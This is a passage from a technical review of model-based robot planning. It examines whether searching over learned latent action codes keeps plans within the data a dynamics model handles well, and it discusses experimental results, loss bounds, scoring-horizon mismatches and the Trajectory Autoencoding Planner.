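| Segment model | codes | 7.23 | 0.21 | 7.91 | 0.13 |
| Segment model | actions | 7.38 | 1.01 | 12.15 | 4.30 |
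| LSTM | actions | 8.15 | 1.65 | 16.06 | 8.44 |
| One-step, trained over 20 steps | actions | 7.89 | 1.58 | 19.01 | 11.47 |
| One-step | actions | 8.69 | 2.27 | 19.65 | 11.71 |

The predicted cost is the real cost minus the gap. On the pushing task it lies between 7.5 and 8.0 in every row, so all five searches found plans that were about equally good according to their models. The real costs in the simulator ranged from 7.9 to 19.7. With the LSTM and the one-step models, the planner found action sequences for which the model predicted that the cylinder would move without being touched, or that the arm would pass through it.

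The first two rows use the same dynamics model, with and without the latent action prior. On pushing, the prior lowered the real cost by about a third and almost eliminated the gap between predicted and real cost. An easier search can't explain this improvement, because the predicted costs were nearly identical, at 7.85 for actions and 7.78 for codes. If the planner had struggled to optimise so many torques, its plans over actions would have had a higher predicted cost than its plans over codes.

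Planning over codes produced smooth torques like those in the training data, while planning over raw actions produced torques that jumped abruptly between values.

On reaching, the prior reduced the real cost only slightly, from 7.38 to 7.23, which could be chance. The search over actions found plans with a lower predicted cost than the search over codes (6.37 against 7.02), but the arm didn't achieve that lower cost when it carried them out. The search probably had fewer model errors to exploit in this task, because an arm that touches nothing is easier to predict. The segment model also fitted held-out trajectories of the basic arm better than those with the cylinder.

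### What the arm experiment leaves open

Mishra and colleagues tested the prior only with their own dynamics model, not with the LSTM or one-step models, so we can't tell whether it would have made up for a poorer model. Better modelling accounted for much of the improvement on the pushing task. Replacing the one-step model with the segment model lowered the real cost by 7.5 when both planners searched over actions, and adding the prior lowered it by a further 4.2.

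The task may also not have needed a learned decoder. The recorded torques were random but smooth, so a plan resembles them more or less whenever it has no sudden jumps. A penalty on abrupt changes might have worked just as well. Training data from a walking robot has much more structure, such as the coordination between legs, which a smoothness penalty would not capture.

Mishra and colleagues also tested the prior by training policies entirely inside a learned model, without further access to the simulator. A policy that uses the prior outputs a code, the decoder turns it into a segment of actions, and the robot executes the first action before the policy chooses again. Policies trained with the segment model and the prior did best on both reaching and pushing. This test is less controlled than the planning test, because a policy that outputs codes receives the previous ten states and actions,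 while the ordinary one-step policy receives only the current state.

One further version of the reaching task added strong noise to the observed states, and another delayed every action by five steps. Policies trained with the segment model were usable with or without the prior, while those trained with the other models generally failed. The dynamics model mattered more than the codes here, perhaps because a model that takes a segment of past states and actions as input can average out noise and account for a delay.

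### Codes inside the dynamics model

Ke and colleagues took up the idea in 2019, with a different design. They train a single recurrent network to generate both the actions and the observations, and the same codes influence both. Let $h_t$ be the network's memory at step $t$, a summary of everything so far. The model assigns a probability to a sequence of observations $o$ and actions $a$ by multiplying three factors per step and averaging over all possible codes:

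$$
p(o_{1:T}, a_{0:T-1}\mid o_0,h_0)=\int \prod_{t=1}^{T}\;
\underbrace{p(c_t\mid h_{t-1})}_{\text{latent prior}}\;
\underbrace{p(a_{t-1}\mid h_{t-1},c_t)}_{\text{action decoder}}\;
\underbrace{p(o_t\mid a_{t-1},h_{t-1},c_t)}_{\text{observation decoder}}\;dc_{1:T}.
$$

To generate one step, the model draws a code from the latent prior, decodes it into an action, and predicts the next observation from the action, the memory and the code. It then updates the memory. Mishra and colleagues use one code for ten actions and a fixed Gaussian prior. Ke and colleagues give each step its own code, and their prior is a learned network whose output depends on the memory. If a robot is in the middle of a turn, this prior can therefore assign higher probability to codes that continue the turn.

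Such a model can easily end up ignoring its codes. The memory already carries a great deal of information about the next observation, so the observation decoder can do well in the short term without them. Ke and colleagues counter this with an extra training term that makes each code carry information about the distant future. A second recurrent network reads each recording backwards from the end, so its memory $b_t$ at step $t$ summarises the observations from $t$ onwards. The encoder $q$ receives both $h_{t-1}$ and $b_t$, and training maximises

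$$
\sum_t \mathbb E_{q}\Big[\log p(o_t\mid a_{t-1},h_{t-1},c_t)+\log p(a_{t-1}\mid h_{t-1},c_t)+\lambda\log p(b_t\mid c_t)\Big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(c_t\mid h_{t-1},b_t)\,\|\,p(c_t\mid h_{t-1})\big).
$$

The first two terms reward accurate reconstruction of the recorded observations and actions. The third, with a small weight $\lambda$, rewards codes that let another network predict the summary of the future. Ke and colleagues don't use this term to train the backward network, which could otherwise learn to make its summaries easier to predict by leaving information out.

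When the robot plans, the encoder has no recorded future to read backwards, so the codes have to come from the latent prior. The KL term prepares the prior for this by training it, though it receives only the past, to match the codes that the encoder produced with access to the future.

The planner is random shooting over codes. On the one task where Ke and colleagues tested it, it worked as follows:

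1. Starting from the current observation, generate 2,048 sequences by drawing codes from the latent prior and decoding them.
2. Add up the predicted reward of each sequence and keep the best one.
3. Execute 19 steps. The robot keeps the codes of the best sequence but decodes them using the real observations as they arrive.
4. Plan again from the state reached.

Because the decoder uses the real observations, the actions can adjust somewhat when events depart from the prediction.

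### The claim that the plan stays where the model is valid

Ke and colleagues write that planning over latent variables ensures that the solution lies within regions where the model is valid. They reason that codes from the latent prior should decode into sequences like the recorded ones, whereas a search over raw actions can produce sequences unlike them. *Efficient Planning in a Compact Latent Action Space* (2022) later gave a similar reason for its own planner.

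Their planner suits this argument better than the gradient search of Mishra and colleagues, because it only selects among draws from the latent prior and doesn't push codes towards higher reward. But "ensures" is still too strong. The training objective encourages the latent prior to match the encoder's codes but doesn't guarantee that it will, and picking the most promising of 2,048 sequences favours any that the model overrates.

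Planning over codes can also fail when every predicted sequence looks like the recordings, because the code affects the predicted observation directly as well as through the action. Suppose a robot pushes a ball that rolls left or right at random, and the goal is on the left. The encoder has information about the future of each recording, so the codes can come to represent which way the ball rolled. A planner that searches for the best codes will then choose one for which the model predicts that the ball rolls left. The predicted sequence is realistic, but the robot can't make the ball roll left by choosing a code.

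Mishra and colleagues' model avoids this because the planner chooses only the codes for actions, and the model draws the codes for outcomes at random. The difference may not matter much in a simulation with little randomness.

A planner that stays near the recordings is also limited to what they contain. Ke and colleagues therefore collect new data during training. They use reinforcement learning to reward an exploration policy for trajectories to which the model assigns low probability. The policy starts from points that the planner has visited, so the new recordings extend the data around behaviour that is already useful. The model then trains on a mixture of old and new recordings. As with PlaNet, the new data can correct some of the model's errors, whatever variables the planner searches over.

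### A comparison between two planners that both use codes

Most of the experiments by Ke and colleagues don't involve planning. In the largest group, the model learned to imitate 10,000 expert trajectories per task. The tasks were a simulated arm, a running robot, a racing car and a puzzle where the agent must find a key and unlock a door. The model earned more reward on all four than a recurrent network that predicts only actions, and on the first three it also beat one that predicts actions and observations without codes. It also assigned a higher probability to held-out videos of the racing car. These results suggest that the codes and the extra training term produce a better model of the recordings, but they can't show whether searching over codes prevents exploitation.

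The planning test used a two-wheeled cart that has to visit a series of goals in order and receives a reward only at every third one. Ke and colleagues compared their method with SeCTAR, which Co-Reyes, Liu and colleagues (2018) had tested on the same task in *Self-Consistent Trajectory Autoencoder*. Ke and colleagues' method earned more reward, averaged over three runs. However, they could not reproduce the published SeCTAR results and used their own SeCTAR results for the comparison.

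SeCTAR already plans over codes. It has one decoder that turns a code into a predicted sequence of states, and another that turns the code and the current state into actions. Its planner draws sequences of codes from a fixed prior, predicts the states each would lead to, and executes the first code of the best sequence. Comparing the two methods therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of searching over codes, because both do it. They differ in model structure, the extra training term, the learned latent prior and the number of steps each code covers, any of which could explain the result. Ke and colleagues did not test a search over raw actions in the same model.

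Co-Reyes and colleagues compared SeCTAR with a planner over raw actions on the cart and three other tasks: navigating in two dimensions, moving blocks and steering a swimming robot. SeCTAR earned more reward on all four. But the other planner used a one-step dynamics model, so the comparison changed both the model and the search variable. To save computing time, they also had the other planner replan only as often as SeCTAR, although replanning after every step is a common way to limit the errors of a one-step model.

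They attribute SeCTAR's advantage to easier predictions. Errors accumulate less when a model predicts a whole stretch of movement at once, and the model has to predict only the results of its own skills, not of arbitrary actions. The second reason resembles the argument for a latent action prior, but the experiment can't separate it from the first. Separating them requires changing only the action space while keeping the planner, the data and the dynamics model's architecture the same, as Couso Coddou and colleagues did in 2026.

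## Does searching over codes keep a plan near the data? The argument by premises

Ke and colleagues' claim that planning over codes keeps a plan where the model is valid is a short version of a longer argument. Written out in full, it has six premises:

1. The dynamics model is accurate on behaviour like its training data.
2. Codes that are likely under the prior decode to actions like those in the data for the current state.
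3. The planner chooses only such codes.
4. Segments of familiar behaviour, joined together, lead to states that the data cover.
5. Some plan made of such segments is good enough for the task.
6. The score ranks these plans correctly.

If the first four premises hold, we can trust the model's predictions for the chosen plan. The plan can still be poor if the codes can't represent a better one or the score ranks the wrong candidate highest.

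### Accuracy on familiar behaviour

Accuracy on familiar behaviour is the safest of these assumptions, because training minimises the model's error on the recordings. But it minimises the average error, which can be low even if the error in rare situations is large. Suppose a situation makes up 1 in 10,000 recorded steps but 1 in 10 of the steps the planner considers. By the first lemma of You et al., the mean squared error in planning can then be up to 1,000 times the error on the recordings, even though the planner never leaves the support of the data.

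Abrupt changes in the environment are also hard for a smooth network to predict. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has to pass through a doorway between two rooms. The planner is a network that proposes and revises plans, and its training penalises actions unlike the recorded ones. In one episode the model predicted well for the first five actions, but then predicted that the agent would stall against the wall, when the real agent went through the doorway.

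### What likely codes decode to

*Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning*, a 2024 survey, describes the second premise as an ideal in which likely codes decode to actions that are likely under the recorded behaviour. According to *LASER* (2026), a decoder can miss this ideal in two ways. If it has learned poorly, it may output actions outside the data, which defeats the purpose of searching over codes. If it is too simple, it cannot reproduce the variety of the recordings.

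A decoder that reproduces every recording can still produce bad actions from codes between those of the recordings. Suppose a small vehicle approaches a tree, and it steers 30 degrees left in half of the recordings and 30 degrees right in the other half. A decoder with a one-dimensional code might turn −1 into the left swerve and +1 into the right one. Decoders of this kind are continuous, so as the code moves from −1 to +1, the steering angle passes through every value in between, including straight ahead into the tree. The codes near zero, midway between the two swerves, are also the most probable under a standard Gaussian.

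Training can make the switch from left to right so abrupt that only codes between −0.01 and 0.01 lead into the tree. These make up about 0.8% of draws from the prior, so a batch of 1,000 candidates contains about eight. These codes do no harm if the model predicts the crash. But no recording contains a crash, and some of the models that Mishra and colleagues tested predicted that an arm would pass through a cylinder.

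CEM can also reach the tree by averaging, because its final plan is usually the mean of the elites. If half the elites pass on the left and half on the right, their mean is near zero, and the planner executes a code it may never have scored. A discrete set of codes prevents this averaging, because no code lies between "left" and "right".

Jia and colleagues found a real example of this with raw actions. In their Wall task, an agent has to go through a single door to reach a goal in the other room. They averaged the 30 segments of recorded actions whose start and end positions best matched the task, then executed the result. The agent goes through the door at different times in different recordings, and the averaged actions solved only 3 of 64 tasks. Ordinary CEM solved 39, and CEM solved 59 when its first batch included recorded segments, which it could then revise.

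Averaging is not always harmful. On 168 new robot-arm tasks from Metaworld, averaging 30 recorded stretches solved 127, while letting the model choose one of the same 30 solved 84 or 87, depending on the model. The arm recordings probably varied around a single movement, so averaging cancelled the variation instead of mixing two routes.

The phrase "in the current state" matters as much as the likelihood of the code. After a quadruped falls, the leg movements that carry it forward when it is standing no longer work. A decoder that does not receive the state will still return the same gait for the same code, and the gait will look ordinary as a sequence of torques. *PLAS* (2020), which trains a policy to output codes, therefore gives its decoder the state. *Parrot* (2020), which uses a decoder to speed up the learning of new tasks, does the same. One of its requirements is that the decoder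 propose only actions relevant to the current state.

This helps a fallen robot only if the recordings include fallen robots. If they don't, the decoder has to extrapolate, just as the dynamics model does. Planning ahead adds another difficulty, because the decoder receives the real state only for the first segment of a plan and the dynamics model's predicted state for later ones. If the model fails to predict a fall during the second segment, the decoder supplies a standing gait for the third.

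### An invertible decoder excludes nothing

Some decoders are invertible, meaning that every code gives exactly one action and every action comes from exactly one code. Normalizing flows have this property by construction. Flow-matching decoders, which turn a noise vector into an action through many small steps, have it if the steps vary smoothly enough. *UniSteer* (2026) includes a proposition that for such a decoder every vector of raw actions has exactly one code.

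With an invertible decoder, every action has a code, including the twitch, so a plan decoded from a code need not resemble the data. Drawing codes from the prior does change how likely each action is to be proposed. Suppose the recorded torques at one joint follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the decoder doubles the code. A torque of 20 then has the code 10. A random draw from the prior will be that far from zero less than once in $10^{22}$ tries, so random shooting will practically never propose it. A gradient search that moves the code by 0.01 per iteration can reach it from zero in 1,000 iterations.

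*Parrot* uses an invertible decoder so that an agent learning new tasks by trial and error can still try actions that the recordings lack. In a planner that cannot correct its model, being able to choose such actions is a risk.

*Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering* (2026) measured the change in likelihood by running a robot policy's decoder backwards. Actions the policy had generated came from codes (noise vectors) of smaller magnitude than actions from a dataset it had not trained on. The magnitude of the code therefore roughly indicates how familiar an action is, though the paper calls it only a pseudo proxy.

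An invertible decoder can restrict behaviour more in practice than in theory. *APC-RL* (2026) notes that a reinforcement-learning agent could in theory undo the decoder's biases and learn any behaviour. In its experiments, however, the biases still influenced the agent, which failed when the demonstrations did not suit the task.

A VAE excludes most actions if its codes have fewer dimensions than the actions. Mishra and colleagues' decoder turned eight numbers into twenty torques, so for a given previous segment its outputs lay on a surface of at most eight dimensions in a twenty-dimensional space. But an unlikely code can still decode to a point on that surface far from any recorded torques.

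### Keeping the planner to likely codes

Maximising predicted reward gives the planner no reason to prefer likely codes. Most work on this problem studies policies that output codes, not planners, but both search for codes with a high predicted value. *Let Offline RL Flow* (2022) showed that with Gaussian codes, allowing codes of larger magnitude produced more actions outside the data.

The obvious remedy is to limit each number in the code to a fixed range, as *PLAS* does. A narrow range excludes most of the recorded behaviour, while a wide one allows combinations of extreme values that hardly ever occur together. This trade-off gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. If the codes of the recordings follow a standard Gaussian in eight dimensions, a limit of one standard deviation on each number keeps only about 5% of them, a limit of two keeps 69%, and a limit of three keeps 98%.

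*Let Offline RL Flow* trains the decoder on codes from a bounded uniform distribution and lets the policy use any of them, which avoids cutting off part of a Gaussian. A fixed range also fits badly if the prior depends on the state, since the likely codes for a standing robot may be unlikely for a fallen one. *Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has the policy output numbers between −1 and 1, then shifts and scales them by the mean and spread of the prior for the current state.

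*LASER* argues that once codes stay within the permitted region, any optimisation method can search it without having to account for unfamiliar actions. This is true only if every code in the region decodes well. The code that steers into the tree lies at the centre of the prior, so no limit on code size will exclude it.

In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) directly tested what happens when a planner can choose codes that don't come from recorded actions. They added a second level of planning to LeWorldModel. An encoder compresses a stretch of recorded actions into a code of 32 numbers, and a new predictor estimates the latent state at the end of that stretch. CEM searches for a sequence of codes that ends near the goal. The first predicted latent state becomes a subgoal, and LeWorldModel's ordinary planner searches for raw actions that lead to it. Because no decoder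 turns the codes into actions, the experiment tests only the choice of codes.

On PushT, with goals 50 steps away, Caselli and colleagues compared the two predicted latent states of a two-stage plan with the recorded ones. With the codes of the recorded actions, the errors were 0.081 for the first stage and 0.216 for the second. With the codes that CEM chose, they were 0.347 and 0.011. In the model's predictions, CEM's plan ended much closer to the recorded end state than the actions that had really led there, but it passed through an intermediate state very different from the recorded one.

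When Caselli and colleagues supplied recorded intermediate states as subgoals, the robot succeeded in 73.3% of episodes. With CEM's subgoals, it succeeded in at most 38.7% when CEM kept replanning them, and in 42.0% when CEM chose two subgoals at the start and the robot followed them in order. This gap suggests that CEM's subgoals were worse than the recorded states, rather than just part of a different route. When CEM was restricted to sampling small variations on the codes of recorded sequences, success rose to 48.7% with replanning and to 64.0% with fixed subgoals. For goals 75 steps away, the best result rose from 15.3% to 32.7%. For goals 25 steps away, the restriction made almost no difference to the best result with replanning, but it lowered success with fixed subgoals by 20 percentage points.

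On a cube-moving task, the restriction only raised the best result at 75 steps from 66.7% to 69.3%, and with one two-stage setting it lowered success from 58.7% to 42.7%. Staying near recorded codes evidently helps when an unrestricted search would exploit the model, but it can hurt otherwise.

### Joining familiar segments

A plan can reach states outside the data even when each of its segments resembles the data. If the recordings show a quadruped making single left turns between stretches of straight walking, a plan with ten left turns in a row may leave the robot off balance in a way that no recording covers. The risk of leaving the data also grows with the number of segments. If each segment has a 95% chance of ending in a state that the data cover, and these chances are independent, all ten segments of a plan will end in covered states about 60% of the time.

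*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes between the support of action sequences and the support of predicted latent states. Minimising the predicted final distance to the goal keeps neither the actions nor the states within their support. A decoder constrains the actions directly but affects the states only through the actions. Giving the decoder the current state helps as long as the training data cover that state. Once the robot has left the covered states, both the decoder and the dynamics model extrapolate.

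The predicted states can also be wrong even when the real ones stay within the data. Caselli and colleagues' predictor had an error of 0.104 on the second stage when it was given the true latent state after the first, and 0.216, about twice as large, when it continued from its own prediction. Both figures are for consecutive codes from a single recording, which is the easiest case. A planner that joins segments from different recordings also relies on the model's predictions for transitions that may never have occurred.

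### What the restriction costs

Codes that exclude bad plans can also exclude good ones. The theorem by You and colleagues bounds a planner's loss at twice the largest gap between predicted and true cost, and it can be extended to include the loss from excluding good plans.

Let $U$ be the set of all plans over raw actions and $R$ the smaller set that the planner can reach through likely codes. Let $u^\star$ be the truly best plan in $U$, $r^\star$ the truly best plan in $R$, and $\hat r$ the plan in $R$ with the lowest predicted cost. As before, $D$ is the true cost. Adding and subtracting $D(r^\star)$ splits the loss into two parts:

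$$
D(\hat r) - D(u^\star) \;=\; \underbrace{D(r^\star) - D(u^\star)}_{\text{loss from excluding better plans}} \;+\; \underbrace{D(\hat r) - D(r^\star)}_{\text{loss from choosing wrongly within } R}.
$$

The theorem applies to the second part, with $R$ as the set of candidates. If $g_R$ is the largest gap between predicted and true cost within $R$, then

$$
D(\hat r) - D(u^\star) \;\le\; \big[D(r^\star) - D(u^\star)\big] + 2g_R .
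$$

In the earlier example, plans A and B resembled recorded gaits, and plan C was a violent jerk. We can add plan E, an efficient movement that no recording contains.

| Plan | True cost | Predicted cost | Gap | Reachable through likely codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | yes |
| B | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | yes |
| C | 8.0 | 0.5 | 7.5 | no |
| E | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | no |

The planner restricted to A and B picks A and loses 0.8, because E's actual cost is only 0.2. The bound on this loss is 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.0. The unrestricted planner picks C and loses 7.8, within a bound of 15. Restriction is better here, but all of its advantage comes from excluding C. A planner that could exclude C and keep E would pick E and lose nothing.

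A better model can reduce the loss from prediction errors, but not the loss from excluded plans. If further training corrected the predicted cost of C to 8.0, the unrestricted planner would pick E, while the restricted one would still lose 0.8. Only a different decoder, a wider range of codes or new recordings could reduce that loss. Restriction gives the better guarantee when the loss from excluded plans is less than $2(g_U - g_R)$, where $g_U$ is the largest gap over all plans. As the model becomes more accurate away from the data, $g_U - g_R$ shrinks.

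The bound also assumes that the search finds the plan in $R$ with the lowest predicted cost. If the search returns a plan whose predicted cost is higher by $\eta$, the bound increases by $\eta$, by the same proof. Searching over codes may reduce $\eta$, even when the model is accurate, because there are fewer numbers to choose.

How much the restriction excludes depends on the task. For each test episode, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, executed 64 stretches of recorded actions that began near the episode's start in the simulator. At least one stretch succeeded in 81% of episodes on PointMaze, where a ball has to move through a maze, but in only 24% on Wall and 12% on PushT. When JEPA-WM was used with a small CEM search over raw actions, at least one of the final candidates succeeded in 90%, 36% and 26% of episodes, respectively.

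The result was the opposite on a Metaworld task in which an arm must reach past a wall. At least one recorded stretch succeeded in 26% of episodes, while none of the planner's own candidates succeeded in any. Zhang and Li selected the recordings without regard to the goal, so a decoder that can vary and combine them should do better than these figures suggest.

Caselli and colleagues also tested a version of their planner in which CEM could choose only from a fixed list of codes, and they varied the length of the list. With 16 codes, success on PushT was 38% for goals 50 steps away and 20% for goals 75 steps away. With 128 codes, it was 44% and 34%, compared with 46% and 20% for continuous codes. The shorter list may have left out useful movements, but with 50 episodes per evaluation run, the six-point difference at 50 steps is weak evidence of this.

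### Does the score pick the right plan?

Even a set of familiar plans that includes a good one is of little use if the score ranks the good one low. Zhang and Li tested this in two released world models, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, without retraining them. The score is the distance between the predicted final latent state and the latent state of the goal image. They ran 144 episodes per task and executed the planner's final candidates from the same starting state to see whether the one with the best score was a good choice.

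They used a small search, with five rounds of 64 candidates, and the search from the models' official evaluation, with 30 rounds of 300 candidates. The table gives the results for JEPA-WM as percentages of episodes, except in the random candidate column, which gives the average success rate of a random candidate. In the last column, the robot replans every five steps.

| Task | Search | Some candidate succeeds | Top-scored candidate succeeds | Random candidate succeeds | Success with replanning |
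|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | small | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 | 89.6 |
| PointMaze | official | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 91.0 |
| PushT | small | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| PushT | official | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 68.1 |
| Wall | small | 36.1 | 29.9 | 3.9 | 54.9 |
| Wall | official | 84.0 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 87.5 |

After the small search, choosing candidates by score worked much better than choosing at random, but on PointMaze it missed more than a third of the available successes. After the official search, choosing by score was no better than choosing at random from the remaining candidates, although the score had guided all 30 rounds and brought the candidates to a good region. The success rate with replanning doesn't reveal this difference, since on PointMaze it was about 90% with either search.

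To find the cause, Zhang and Li replaced the predicted final state with the encoding of the state that each candidate really reached. They scored the choices on a scale where 0 means always picking the best candidate and 1 means doing no better than chance. For JEPA-WM's final candidates from the small search, this improved the score from 0.61 to 0.06 on PointMaze, so wrong predictions caused nearly all of the bad choices there. On PushT the score improved only from 0.58 to 0.53. Most of the problem there would remain even with a perfect dynamics model, because the distance between latent states was a poor measure of success.

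A planner over latent actions could avoid some wrong predictions, but it would use the same distance. Zhang and Li did not test such a planner. Their recorded action sequences are the closest substitute, and the score ranked these with only slightly less error than unselected random candidates on PointMaze (0.31 against 0.39) and PushT (0.27 against 0.31), but with much less error on Wall (0.05 against 0.37). On PointMaze, most of the error with recorded actions again came from the predictions, since using the real final states reduced it to 0.07.

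For the arm that has to reach past a wall, the score on recorded actions was 1.99, far worse than chance. The cost never ranked a successful recording first, and using the real final states improved the score only to 1.75. This seems to conflict with Jia and colleagues' finding that the cost works well on real outcomes in Metaworld, but they built their tasks so that a plan could reach the goal within its horizon. The official Metaworld goals are much further away, and distance to a remote goal may be a poor way to judge the next 30 steps.

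Jia and colleagues' tasks show that bad predictions can also lead to poor choices among recorded actions. Of the 168 Metaworld tasks, 95% had at least one successful sequence among the 30 recorded ones. Choosing by cost found a successful sequence in 80% of tasks when the cost was computed on real outcomes, but in only 50% with DINO-WM's predictions and 52% with JEPA-WM's. Choosing at random succeeded in 45%. The recordings matched each task's hand position but not necessarily its object position, so some of these actions may have been unfamiliar in the state where the robot used them.

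### Scoring a moment that never arrives

A score can also be accurate but measure the wrong time step. Many planners score a plan by its predicted state at the end of the horizon, step $H$, but execute only the first $K$ steps before planning again, so the robot abandons each plan before step $H$. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang traced failures of LeWorldModel-style planners to this mismatch.

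Scoring the predicted state at step $K$ instead repaired performance on PushT and the two-room navigation task. Summing the cost over every step of the plan substantially repaired performance on a broader set of standard tasks. Neither the encoder nor the dynamics model had been the main problem.

Correcting the time step was not enough on TwoRoom Far Door, a deceptive navigation task. The best planner using a single latent cost succeeded in 26.5% of cases, while planners that chose intermediate waypoints and used a local controller to move between them succeeded in 78.8% to 92.7%. Retrieving the nearest recorded behaviour also performed competitively, so the gain did not necessarily require sophisticated planning.

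Bansal and colleagues explain how the mismatch can keep a robot from arriving. They give an example of two plans, each with five blocks of actions, for a goal that is one block away. The numbers are predicted distances to the goal after each block:

| Plan | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delays arrival | 0.090 | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Arrives and stays | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |

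A score based only on block 5 rates them equally. If the planner picks the first plan, the robot executes block 1 and ends at a distance of 0.090. The planner then makes a new five-block plan with a new deadline and can put off arriving again.

Bansal and colleagues fitted the distance after each replan for their own planner on PushT as $D_{n+1} = 0.579\,D_n + 0.041$. Each replan removes 42% of the remaining distance but adds 0.041, so the distance settles at 0.041 / 0.421 ≈ 0.097, however long the robot continues. Allowing four times as many steps did not raise the success rate.

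This planner succeeded in 52% of episodes when it replanned after every block and in 88% when it executed all five blocks. After Bansal and colleagues trained it to reach each goal when the recording did, its success rate with frequent replanning rose to 94%. The gap was even larger for CEM with the same world model, which succeeded in 34% of episodes with frequent replanning and 90% without. Each figure comes from 50 episodes, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

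Replanning does not always have this effect. It raised success in every comparison by Zhang and Li, even though their planners also scored only the final state. Zhang and Li used different world models and shorter episodes, but neither study isolates the reason the results differ.

Making actions more familiar did not fix the delay. When Bansal and colleagues removed the penalty on unfamiliar actions, the share of action blocks outside the region they counted as familiar rose from 19% to 65%, but the success rate was 50% with the penalty and 52% without it.

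Caselli and colleagues' results on PushT follow the same pattern. For goals 25 steps away, their two-stage planner succeeded in 28.0% of episodes when it kept replanning both stages, and in 28.7% when it also kept its codes near recorded ones. When the robot instead followed the original two subgoals in order, with the codes unrestricted, it succeeded in 90.7%.

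## Codes for whole trajectories, with a threshold on their probability

One way to keep a planner to likely codes is to include their probability in the score. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues did this in 2022 in the Trajectory Autoencoding Planner (TAP), described in *Efficient Planning in a Compact Latent Action Space*. They also tested versions of TAP with single parts changed or removed, so the effect of the codes can be separated from the effect of the score.

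### How TAP plans

TAP learns from recordings of states, actions and rewards. Each time step also has a return-to-go, the sum of the later rewards in that recording, with distant rewards counting slightly less. An encoder compresses every stretch of three time steps into a vector $x$, and TAP replaces $x$ with the nearest entry in a codebook of 512 learned vectors $e_1, \dots, e_{512}$:

$$c = \arg\min_k \|x - e_k\|.$$

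The index $c$ is the latent action. An autoencoder with such a codebook is a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE). Its codes are discrete, so the planner can't average two of them.

The decoder takes the current state and a sequence of codes and returns a whole trajectory of states, actions, rewards and returns-to-go. It therefore also replaces the dynamics model, but it accepts only codes, not raw actions. For a robot hand with 24 action dimensions, a single code must determine 72 motor commands and their results. One of 512 codes can be enough because the decoder already has the current state, and the code only has to select one of the familiar continuations.

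Another network, the prior, learns how probable each code is, given the current state and the codes before it. The planner draws codes from this prior in a beam search, which builds plans piece by piece. For walking and running robots, a plan has five codes and covers 15 time steps:

1. Draw codes for the first three time steps from the prior.
2. Decode and score these partial plans, and keep the best 64.
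3. Extend each of the 64 with four different codes drawn from the prior, which gives 256 longer plans.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the plans have five codes.
5. Execute the first action of the best plan, then plan again from the state reached.

There are about 35 trillion possible sequences of five codes, of which the search decodes little more than a thousand.

### The score

For a plan of $M$ codes that covers $T$ time steps, the score is

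$$
\underbrace{\sum_{t}\gamma^t \hat r_t+\gamma^T\hat R_T}_{\text{predicted return}}\;+\;\alpha\,\ln\min\big(p(c_1,\dots,c_M\mid s_1),\;b^M\big).
$$

The predicted return consists of the rewards $\hat r_t$ within the plan and the return-to-go $\hat R_T$ at its end. The discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. In the last term, $p$ is the prior's probability for the whole code sequence and $b^M$ is the threshold, usually with $b = 0.05$. The weight $\alpha$ is larger than the highest return.

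Above the threshold, the last term is the same for every plan, so only the predicted return affects their ranking. Below it, the score falls by $\alpha$ points each time the probability shrinks by a factor of about 2.7. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 100, that $\alpha = 100$, and that plans have two codes, so the threshold is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$.

| Plan | Predicted return | Probability | Probability term | Score |
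|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.04 | −599 | −539 |
| B | 70 | 0.003 | −599 | −529 |
| C | 95 | 0.00005 | −990 | −895 |

Plan C has the highest predicted return, but the planner doesn't choose it because its probability is too low. Plans A and B are both above the threshold, so the planner chooses B for its higher predicted return, although A is 13 times as probable.

Scores fall steeply below the threshold, but a plan just below it can still beat one above it. For example, a plan with a probability of 0.0024 and a predicted return of 80 would score −523 and beat B. A plan is sure to lose to every plan above the threshold only if its probability is less than about 37% of the threshold.

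The threshold also applies to the sequence as a whole, so likely codes can offset an unlikely one. If four codes in a five-code plan have a probability of 0.5 each, the fifth can have a probability as low as 5 in a million and the plan still passes. This weakness in the scoring rarely matters, because TAP's beam search draws codes from the prior and would almost never draw one that unlikely.

### Results by action dimension

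Jiang and colleagues mainly compared TAP with the Trajectory Transformer (TT), which also uses beam search and a similar network but predicts and searches over the individual numbers in the states and actions. On these benchmarks, a score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert policy, though scores can exceed 100. Each robot has several sets of recordings, from mediocre to expert behaviour, and each set counts as one task.

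| Robot | Action dimensions | TAP | TT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3 | 85.4 | 87.5 |
| Halfcheetah and walker (two legs) | 6 | 69.5 | 74.6 |
| Ant (four legs) | 8 | 105.8 | 92.1 |
| Robot hand | 24 | 51.9 | 20.1 |

TAP and TT performed almost equally over all twelve locomotion tasks, with average scores of 82.5 for TAP and 82.2 for TT. TAP scored slightly lower than TT on the simpler robots, higher on the ant, and much higher on the hand.

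More than half of TAP's lead over TT on the hand comes from two of the twelve tasks, hammering a nail and moving a ball to a target, both with expert recordings. TAP scored 127.6 and 105.8 on these, while TT scored 15.5 and 10.3. Imitating the recordings without planning scored 125.6 and 101.3, so much of the lead probably reflects TT's trouble with high-dimensional data rather than better planning by TAP.

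When the recordings came from people or from a policy that imitated people, every method scored near zero on the same two tasks, at most 5.2 for hammering and 0.2 for moving the ball.

### Faster search and safer plans

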